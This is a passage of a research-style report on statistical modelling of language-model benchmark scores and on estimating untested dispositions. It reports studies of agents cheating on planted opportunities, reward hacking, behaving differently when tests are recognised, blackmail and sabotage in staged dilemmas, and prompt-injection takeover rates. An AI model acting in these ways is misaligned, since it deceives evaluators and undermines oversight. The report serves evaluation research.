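| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Comparison with random data | 1 |
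| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 reasoning and language tasks | Comparison with random data | 5, of which 3 large |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | Items from 6 benchmarks | Fit of proposed structures | 1 general, 6 specific |
| Huang and Gu | 5,055 | 858 questions | Stable and interpretable results | 3 |

The number of factors also varies between studies, with two in BenchPress and four in the work of Cai and colleagues. It varies even though four of the studies in the table use results from the same source, the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

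### Why the counts differ

One reason is the choice of benchmarks. A factor model can detect an ability only if several benchmarks need it, and treats an ability that only one needs as noise. Haznitrama and colleagues used ten popular benchmarks, all with loadings above 0.76, and concluded that many of them measure the same thing. They also gave ten models tests adapted from neuropsychology. Scores on one test, visual pattern puzzles, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, but several tests of this kind might well add a second factor.

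The estimated abilities also depend on the range of models in the sample. If two benchmarks each have a loading of 0.9 on a general ability, they correlate at 0.81. Among models whose general ability has a third of the standard deviation, the correlation falls to 0.32. A sample that runs from tiny models to the strongest ones therefore tends to produce a dominant general factor, while a sample of similar models gives specific abilities more weight.

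Many studies also treat related models as independent. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. If 4,000 entries came from 50 families of 80 models each, and scores within a family correlated at 0.5, their average would be about as precise as one from 99 independent models. A quirk shared by hundreds of related models can also be mistaken for an ability. Ilić and Gignac reduced this problem by cutting their sample from 3,862 models to 591.

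Studies use different rules for choosing the number of factors. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with an eigenvalue above 1, which explain more variance than a single task does, and required the factors to together explain at least 85% of the variance. They do not claim that the resulting eight factors are the one correct number. In a table of 60 models and 44 unrelated tasks, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1 by chance. Parallel analysis guards against this by keeping only factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from random tables of the same size. The largest chance eigenvalue is about 3.4 with 60 models and 44 tasks, but only 1.14 with 4,395 models and 19 tasks, so larger studies can detect weaker factors.

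### Six structures compared

Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures on the same items. In the table below, RMSEA measures how badly a structure reproduces the observed correlations, so lower is better. AUC is calculated on results held out from the fit. It is the chance that a structure gives a randomly chosen pass a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen fail. Guessing would give 0.5.

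| Structure | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One ability per benchmark, uncorrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One ability per benchmark, linked by a general ability | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| One ability per benchmark, freely correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General ability plus uncorrelated specific abilities | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General ability plus correlated specific abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

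They chose the fifth structure. The sixth matches the correlations slightly better but predicts much worse, which suggests overfitting. The first predicts as well as the fifth even though it wrongly assumes that benchmarks are unrelated. This is probably because a model's results on a benchmark's other items are enough to predict its result on a held-out item, so the links between benchmarks hardly matter.

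Hardy and colleagues also assigned items to benchmarks at random and refitted the structures. The flexible ones could still fit well, so a good fit is weak evidence that each benchmark measures a separate ability. All six structures also underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks are related.

### General ability or model size

In the structure that Hardy and colleagues chose, the general ability rises steeply with model size. Of the specific abilities, only the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, also clearly rises with size. Hardy and colleagues regard the general factor as real, but Kearns, using the same version of the leaderboard, concludes that such a factor is mostly a stand-in for model size.

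Kearns's statistical model joins a factor model to a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from size. The ability k of a model with nᵢ parameters is

zᵢₖ = wₖ log nᵢ + eᵢₖ,

where wₖ is the effect of size and eᵢₖ is everything else. Task scores then depend on these abilities through loadings, plus noise. Before fitting, Kearns converts each score s to log((s − c) / (1 − s)), where c is the score from guessing, because scores follow an S-shaped curve.

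In an ordinary factor model of the unconverted scores, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. In the combined model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The first covers counting and simple parsing, and the second covers sarcasm, humour and causal judgement. The third covers keeping track of changes over several steps, which only the largest models do well.

The apparent loss of the general factor seems to come from converting the scores, not from accounting for size, because the converted scores gave almost the same split without the size term (41%, 37% and 14%) as with it. Adding size improved the AIC from 222,038 to 218,743, but measures of fit such as RMSEA became slightly worse.

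Other results in the thesis also suggest that the general factor reflects more than model size. Size accounts for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. Controlling for size lowers the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so among models of the same size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on others. Some of the remaining correlation may come from the amount and quality of training data, which Kearns's model does not include.

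The factor could be a real ability even if it were strongly linked to model size, since size may be one of the causes of general ability. Vocabulary, for example, is a real ability even though it grows with age in children.

### Benchmarks with the same label

If an ability such as reasoning is real and benchmarks measure it, models should rank similarly on different reasoning benchmarks. Psychologists call this convergent validity. These rankings should also be less similar to rankings on tests of other abilities than to each other, which is discriminant validity. Both are parts of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its creators say it measures.

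In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measure. They dropped eight because of saturation or formatting problems. Among the remaining 48, reasoning and knowledge benchmarks often correlated as strongly across the two groups as within them. Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed, and many correlations among tests of refusal, bias or unsafe-content detection were close to zero or negative. The tests may still be good, since a label like "bias" can cover several different things.

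Desai and colleagues also tested whether a pair of benchmarks needs one latent variable or two, by comparing how well each option predicted held-out items. A second variable raised the AUC by 0.011 on average for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. For a test of refusing harmful requests paired with a test of wrongly refusing harmless ones, the gain was 0.062. These two refusal tendencies are therefore clearly distinct, but whether a benchmark is labelled "reasoning" or "knowledge" makes little difference.

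The comparison does not adjust for a general ability, so it could miss real differences. Suppose every benchmark has a loading of 0.8 on a general ability and 0.4 on the ability in its label. Two benchmarks with the same label then correlate at 0.80, while two with different labels correlate at 0.64. With 53 models, a difference of this size is easy to miss. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the main shared component first, but leave that to later work.

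Agreement between benchmarks can depend more on how they grade answers than on what they are about. When Desai and colleagues distinguished multiple choice, exact matching of free answers and grading by a language model, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a label. When they only distinguished grading by a language model from everything else, sharing a label no longer predicted agreement. A factor that appears to be an ability may therefore partly reflect the graders' preferences.

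One example is the accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias. An item might describe a man and a woman who both go to the gym, followed by the question of which one is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. The average correlation between model rankings on BBQ accuracy and on reasoning benchmarks is 0.15 higher than that with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish for a new commercial model, so a reported improvement in bias may reflect better reasoning rather than less prejudice.

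### Three named abilities and no clear leader

Huang and Gu's application to language models has the same problem with names. They took 858 questions from six benchmarks and 5,055 models that had answered all of them, fitted three factors and rotated them with Varimax. They named the factors after the questions with the highest loadings:

| Name | Main source of questions |
|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | GSM8K, school mathematics problems |
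| Procedural commonsense | HellaSwag and WinoGrande, everyday situations |
| Misconception resistance | TruthfulQA, questions that invite common errors |

The factors' names are plausible, but two of the three largely coincide with a single benchmark. "Misconception resistance" could be a general tendency to avoid popular errors, or it could be whatever helps a model score well on TruthfulQA, including familiarity with its style of question. A different test of misconceptions would help distinguish these explanations.

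Huang and Gu also computed confidence intervals for each model's rank on each ability. For each ability, they show the five models with the highest estimates. All of these models' intervals include first place, and many span dozens or hundreds of ranks.

The intervals are wide because they must be correct for all models at once. With 5,055 models there are about 12.8 million pairs to compare, so a difference has to exceed roughly five or six standard errors, instead of the usual two, to count as real. If two models each pass 90% of the 237 GSM8K questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.8 points. A lead would therefore have to be about 15 points, but no model can beat a score of 90% by more than 10. Huang and Gu's intervals are also conservative. In their simulations, 95% intervals for ranks were correct every time.

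Hardy and colleagues found a similar weakness at the top of the leaderboard. When they ranked models by estimated general ability instead of published average, about 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1%.

### Prediction and cause

The best argument for taking estimated abilities seriously is that they predict new results. Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the lower-scoring 80% of models to predict how the top 20% would do on the missing task. The average squared error on the converted scale was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone, so the abilities clearly contain information that size does not.

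But principal components, the combinations of scores that vary most, did nearly as well, even though they are not meant to represent abilities. Their average error was 1.47. The difference from the abilities Kearns estimated was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

Predicting benchmark scores requires only that the correlations between benchmarks persist, and different causes can produce the same correlations. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each benchmark draws on a random 80 of them and weights them equally. Two benchmarks then share 64 skills on average and correlate at about 0.8. A single factor with loadings of 0.89 fits these correlations well and would predict scores on new benchmarks of the same kind, although nothing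 in the models corresponds to it.

The two explanations imply different effects of training. If one ability produces the scores on two benchmarks, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.4, training that works through that ability should raise the first score by twice as many standard deviations as the second. If the scores come from many small skills, training could improve a few of those skills and leave most benchmark scores almost unchanged.

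Existing leaderboards offer only hints about this. After adjusting for model size and contributor, Hardy and colleagues found that models set up with a chat template, a fixed format for conversations, did much better on the ability specific to following instructions and worse on the one specific to reasoning about stories. But these models may also differ from the others in other ways, so the template may not be the cause. In a controlled experiment, researchers would train copies of one model differently and compare the changes in their scores with the loadings. Kearns makes no causal claims for the estimated abilities, but suggests intervening on the circuits inside the models that are linked to a capability.

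## Whether untested dispositions can be estimated

Evaluators often have no test result on whether an agent would sabotage a task or hide its mistakes. How far the rest of the score table can help depends on which models have taken a test of the disposition:

| Who has taken a relevant test | What an estimate would rest on | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This model, on some of the tests | The model's own results | The usual errors from few or selectively published results |
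| Only other models | Correlations, in those models, between the disposition and scores that this model also has | The correlations may not hold for this model |
| No model, or none that showed the disposition | Assumptions from outside the table | No result can correct a wrong assumption |

If no test has revealed a disposition in any model, nothing in the table connects it to the other columns. The data therefore cannot identify its average, spread or loadings, and EM would return their starting values.

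### Two hidden types

When results are pass or fail, a mixture model is called a latent class model. With two types, a share π of the AI models are cheat-prone. A cheat-prone model cheats on test j with probability aⱼ, and any other model with probability bⱼ. Within each type, results on different tests are independent, so all correlation between tests comes from the mixture of types. Medical researchers use latent class models to judge diagnostic tests when nobody knows for certain which patients are ill.

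Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if model i cheated on test j and 0 if it did not. The probability Aᵢ of the model's results, if it is cheat-prone, is the product of aⱼ over the tests on which it cheated and 1 − aⱼ over those on which it did not. Bᵢ is the same product with bⱼ. The E-step computes the probability that the model is cheat-prone:

wᵢ = πAᵢ / (πAᵢ + (1 − π)Bᵢ).

The M-step then recomputes the share and the rates:

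π ← (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ,

aⱼ ← Σᵢ wᵢxᵢⱼ / Σᵢ wᵢ,  bⱼ ← Σᵢ (1 − wᵢ)xᵢⱼ / Σᵢ (1 − wᵢ).

The sums for aⱼ and bⱼ cover only the models that took test j. With three tests and starting values of π = 0.2, a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, a model that cheated on tests 1 and 2 but not on test 3 has A = 0.144 and B = 0.009, which gives w = 0.80. A model that never cheated has w = 0.02, one that cheated once has 0.23, and one that cheated on all three tests has 0.98.

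Suppose ten models took the three tests. Six did not cheat, one cheated only on test 1, one only on test 2, one on tests 1 and 2, and one on all three. The weights add up to 2.37, so π rises to 2.37/10 ≈ 0.24. The three models that cheated on test 1 have a combined weight of 2.01, so a₁ rises to 2.01/2.37 ≈ 0.85.

### Counting parameters

Each test adds two rates to the model's parameters, and the share π is one more parameter. The data are the shares of models with each possible pattern of results. J tests have 2ᴶ possible patterns, but the shares add up to 1, so only 2ᴶ − 1 of them can vary freely.

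| Tests | Parameters | Free data values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

With two tests, very different populations can produce the same data. In this invented example, either half of all models are mildly cheat-prone or a tenth are strongly so:

| | Half cheat-prone | A tenth cheat-prone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cheating on each test, cheat-prone models | 35% | 65% |
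| Chance of cheating on each test, other models | 5% | 15% |
| Models that cheat on both tests | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Models that cheat on neither | 66.25% | 66.25% |
| Probability that a model with two clean results is cheat-prone | 32% | 1.8% |

Testing more models on the same two tests would never show which version is right, although the answer matters a great deal for a model with two clean results. A third test with the same rates could distinguish the versions, since 2.2% of models would cheat on all three tests in one and 3.1% in the other. But detecting such a small difference reliably would take several hundred models.

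Seven data values can determine seven parameters only if the two types differ on all three tests. Three tests leave no spare values for checking whether results are independent within each type, but four tests leave six. The check matters because a shared format or grader can also make tests agree.

A second group of models can replace the third test. If the two groups contain different shares of cheat-prone models, two tests give six parameters and six free data values. This assumes that each test has the same rates a and b in both groups.

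### A rare disposition

Suppose that 1% of models have a dangerous disposition, which appears in 5% of their test runs and never in those of other models. A model that has it would produce 50 clean runs with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. After 50 clean runs, the probability that a model has the disposition is therefore

0.01 × 0.077 / (0.01 × 0.077 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0008,

or about 0.08%. If the disposition never appears under test, a model that has it produces 50 clean runs with certainty, just like any other model. The probability then stays at 1% however many runs the evaluator adds. Someone who considers both versions equally likely ends up in between:

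| Clean runs | Appears in 5% of runs | Never appears under test | Either, with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.54% |
| 100 | 0.006% | 1% | 0.51% |

The last column never falls below 0.5%. That floor comes entirely from the initial judgement about whether tests can reveal the disposition, so clean runs can't change it. Clean runs do change which version of the disposition is the greater worry. After 50 of them, if the model has the disposition, there is a 93% chance that it has the version that tests never reveal.

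Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a model could have a disposition that never appears in testing. A disposition can also be rare even if it doesn't depend on recognising a test. If it appears in one run in a thousand, lowering the estimated probability that the model has it to 0.08% takes about 2,560 runs without an appearance, instead of 50. A model with that disposition would still show it about a thousand times in a million tasks.

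### Do tests of disposition go together?

If a model has not been tested for a disposition, that disposition can be estimated from other tests only if they correlate with it. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each of six safety benchmarks. They consider it ill-posed to validate one benchmark's estimates against another's, because the benchmarks cover different kinds of harm.

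Some of their latent variables are not clearly dispositions either. One benchmark, WMDP (Bio), asks multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a bioweapon, and a correct answer counts as unsafe. A model that knows little biology therefore gets a high "safety ability", so this variable is biology knowledge with its sign reversed. On another benchmark, 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of 1,000 items, yet their estimates range from 1.19 to 6.06. The ranking at the top depends on very few unsafe responses, since a model at 99.9% gave only one.

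Some safety scores are negatively correlated even though their labels suggest they should rise together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted badly, while three factors explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but warn that the names only summarise the loadings. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model's refusal strictness does not help predict its truthfulness, as those two factors correlate at 0.01.

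Desai and colleagues found that, among benchmarks with the same label, adding a second latent variable raised the AUC by 0.032 on average for safety benchmarks but by only 0.012 for ability benchmarks.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) reports the most favourable result. It tested 24 models in 904 staged conversations covering 37 behaviours, such as honesty under pressure and accepting correction. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and one general factor explained 60% of the variance. Correlations are much weaker in other collections of tests. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.107 between alignment evaluations, which is more than chance would produce. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.22 between safety benchmarks for agents,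 and treats this as too weak to infer a common safety factor.

To see what such numbers are worth for prediction, suppose that every pair of tests has the same correlation and that it is known exactly:

| Correlation between tests | Variance explained by one other test | Variance explained by 36 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 (Petrova and Burden) | 29% | 53% |
| 0.22 (*Safety, or Just Capability?*) | 5% | 20% |
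| 0.107 (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*) | 1% | 9% |

The figure of 0.54 may be too high for this purpose. All 37 behaviours share a format, and a single language model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded every conversation. Its scores correlated well with human raters' scores (0.84), but it rarely picked out the same faults as the raters (an overlap of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1). The general factor may therefore partly reflect the grader's overall impressions.

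### Ability, opportunity and cheating

Public tables consist mainly of ability scores, so estimating untested dispositions from them depends largely on whether abilities predict dispositions. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. With a correlation that weak, knowing a model's quality rating reduces the standard error of a prediction of its safety by about half a per cent.

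The connection is more complicated for cheating. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) gave agents difficult assignments, each with a planted opportunity to cheat. In one task, an agent has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the file is allowed, but trying to read it counts as cheating. The older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of these opportunities than current agents did, and acted on a smaller share of those they found.

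A cheating rate is thus the product of an ability and a disposition:

P(cheats) = P(finds the opportunity) × P(takes it once found).

An agent that finds 90% of the opportunities and takes half of those has an overall rate of 45%. An agent that finds 45% and takes them all has the same rate, but its rate would double if it found as many as the first. Recording whether the agent found the clue, as Phan and colleagues did, separates finding opportunities from taking them, which the overall rate alone cannot do.

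The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Cheating can inflate ability scores, so a correlation between cheating and ability scores may be an artefact of the scoring.

Even tests of the same disposition can disagree. These are the rates, in per cent, at which six of the nine agents in CheatBench cheated in four of its ten categories:

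| Agent | Creative writing | Biology | Mathematics | Software | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 20 | 62 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 35 | 92 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35 | 70 | 90 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 90 | 95 | 0 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 95 | 52 | 68 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 15 | 78 |

Across all nine agents, the cheating rates for writing and biology correlate at 0.96, so either would be a good substitute for the other. Writing and software correlate at 0.15, and mathematics and software at −0.60, although with nine agents the last figure could be anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.1. Someone who had tested GPT-6 Sol only on software would have seen no cheating. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they planted.

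The rates also depend on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and act as an agent. On nine of the categories, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 42% of the time in its developer's own harness and 97% of the time in a general one. A single number for a model's disposition to cheat would have to average over harnesses or apply to only one.

A second set of tests makes it possible to compare some of the same models. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker in December with 17 benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking, meaning that an agent exploits how a task is scored instead of doing it. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the rates across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, at 0.8%. Four models appear in both sets of results:

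| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 9.5% or less |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |

Both tests place the first two models well below the last two, which suggests that the tests measure something in common. The rates are much less consistent, since GPT-6 Astra cheated at least five times as often in CheatBench as in the other test. Models' relative ranking may therefore carry over to a new test even when their rates do not.

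Gray Swan also measures how often hostile instructions hidden in a document or web page take over an agent. Attacks succeeded least often against Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%), while 64.7% succeeded against Kimi K3.1 Pro. Different models did best on the cheating test, but the best and worst published results cover different models on each test, so they can't show how strongly the two dispositions correlate.

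### How training can break a loading

Even a correlation that held in every past model can fail for the next one, because developers train on what they measure. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with staged dilemmas in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases. They then trained it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well:

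| Training | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None of this kind | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour | 15% |
| Examples that also explain the reasons | 3% |
| The same kind of examples, nearly three times as many | 1% |

The test result improved greatly, but separate automated audits found no less misbehaviour than before. A factor model fitted to earlier models would have missed this. Suppose the test has a loading of 0.8 on a general disposition to behave well, and training raises the test score by two standard deviations. With no other results, the E-step estimate of the disposition rises by 1.6 standard deviations. If the training affected only the test, the true improvement is zero. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

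A different kind of training had broader effects. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. About 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model also did better on the audits. Because the conversations are very different from the test, an improvement on the test is better evidence of a general change.

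Two models with the same score can differ in how well that score predicts their other behaviour, depending on how they were trained. Score tables rarely record this. If an analyst knows that a developer trained its models on something close to a benchmark, the analyst could drop those models' scores on it when estimating the disposition, or give the benchmark a separate loading for them.

### Why interventions can identify more

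Two dispositions can be impossible to tell apart if they lead to the same behaviour in every recorded situation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example in which one model does what its developers want, while another does what it believes its grader (the automated process that scores its work) will reward. Both models behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

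A small equation shows why more data of this kind can't help. Let g be 1 if a model believes that the grader favours some action and −1 if it believes the grader favours the opposite, and let d be the same for the developers. Suppose the model takes the action with probability p, where

log(p / (1 − p)) = c + αg + βd.

If g and d always agree, the data depend only on the sum α + β. A model that gives weight only to the grader (α = 2, β = 0) then produces the same data as one that gives weight only to the developers (α = 0, β = 2). Intervening to set g to 1 and d to −1 in one copy of a model, and the reverse in another, produces a difference of 2(α − β) between the copies, which is 4 for the first model and −4 for the second.

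Højmark and colleagues made this intervention by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards completing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses the roles. Changing only the model's belief about the grader would have given ambiguous results, because the model might infer that its users or developers want the same thing and act to please them.

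In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't complete its task without it. The full paper, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the rates of broken promises for two stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
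|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

At the late stage, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. It broke its promise 9% of the time under one belief, which would look reassuring in a score table, but nearly ten times as often under the opposite belief.

Such an estimate also needs checking, but no one knows a real model's true aims, so Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. A model that another group had trained to reward-hack shifted 86 points towards the grader, compared with 33 for the original model.

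A difference of zero could mean that the grader and the developers matter equally or that neither matters. The documents may also favour one side in ways unrelated to the model's aims. Højmark and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, which were mostly programming.

### Inferring serious dispositions from mild ones

Gray Swan argues that untested dispositions can be inferred from tested ones. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the company says models often learn to cheat in training, where passing a check earns a reward whether or not they did the task. If the habit is general, it will also appear in higher-stakes tasks.

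Experiments support this. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training a model to exploit scoring in low-harm tasks raised its rate of successful exploits in seriously harmful tasks from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of exploits that evade oversight from 23% to 50%. Because the training caused the change, mild and serious cheating seem to share something inside the model. A correlation across models could not have shown this. These results, together with the general factor of Petrova and Burden and the broad effect of advice training, are a good reason to treat a bad result on a mild test as a warning.

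A good result in mild cases is weaker evidence than a bad one, because learning to cheat in mild cases can lead to serious cheating, but a model that never cheats in mild cases may still cheat in serious ones for other reasons. The tasks in the experiment were also synthetic and similar in structure, which makes it easier for a habit to spread. The strength of the link may also depend on the model family. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models extended a trained habit of cheating to new programming problems much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, so a loading estimated on one family could be badly wrong for the other.

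In Petrova and Burden's data, models with higher scores on self-preservation tended to have lower scores on general alignment, which is an exception to the general factor. If nobody had tested self-preservation, the general factor would have predicted those scores in the wrong direction, and nothing in the other 36 columns would have revealed the mistake.

Suppose again that 1% of models have a serious disposition. If 80% of those models and 20% of other models would fail a related mild test, then failing the test raises the probability that a model has the disposition to 3.9%, and passing lowers it to 0.25%. If both groups fail equally often, the result doesn't change the probability. When no model has ever shown the disposition, existing evaluation results can't provide the 80% figure. Researchers can estimate it by deliberately training models to have the disposition and giving them the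 mild test, but they then have to assume that models that acquire the disposition by accident would fail equally often.
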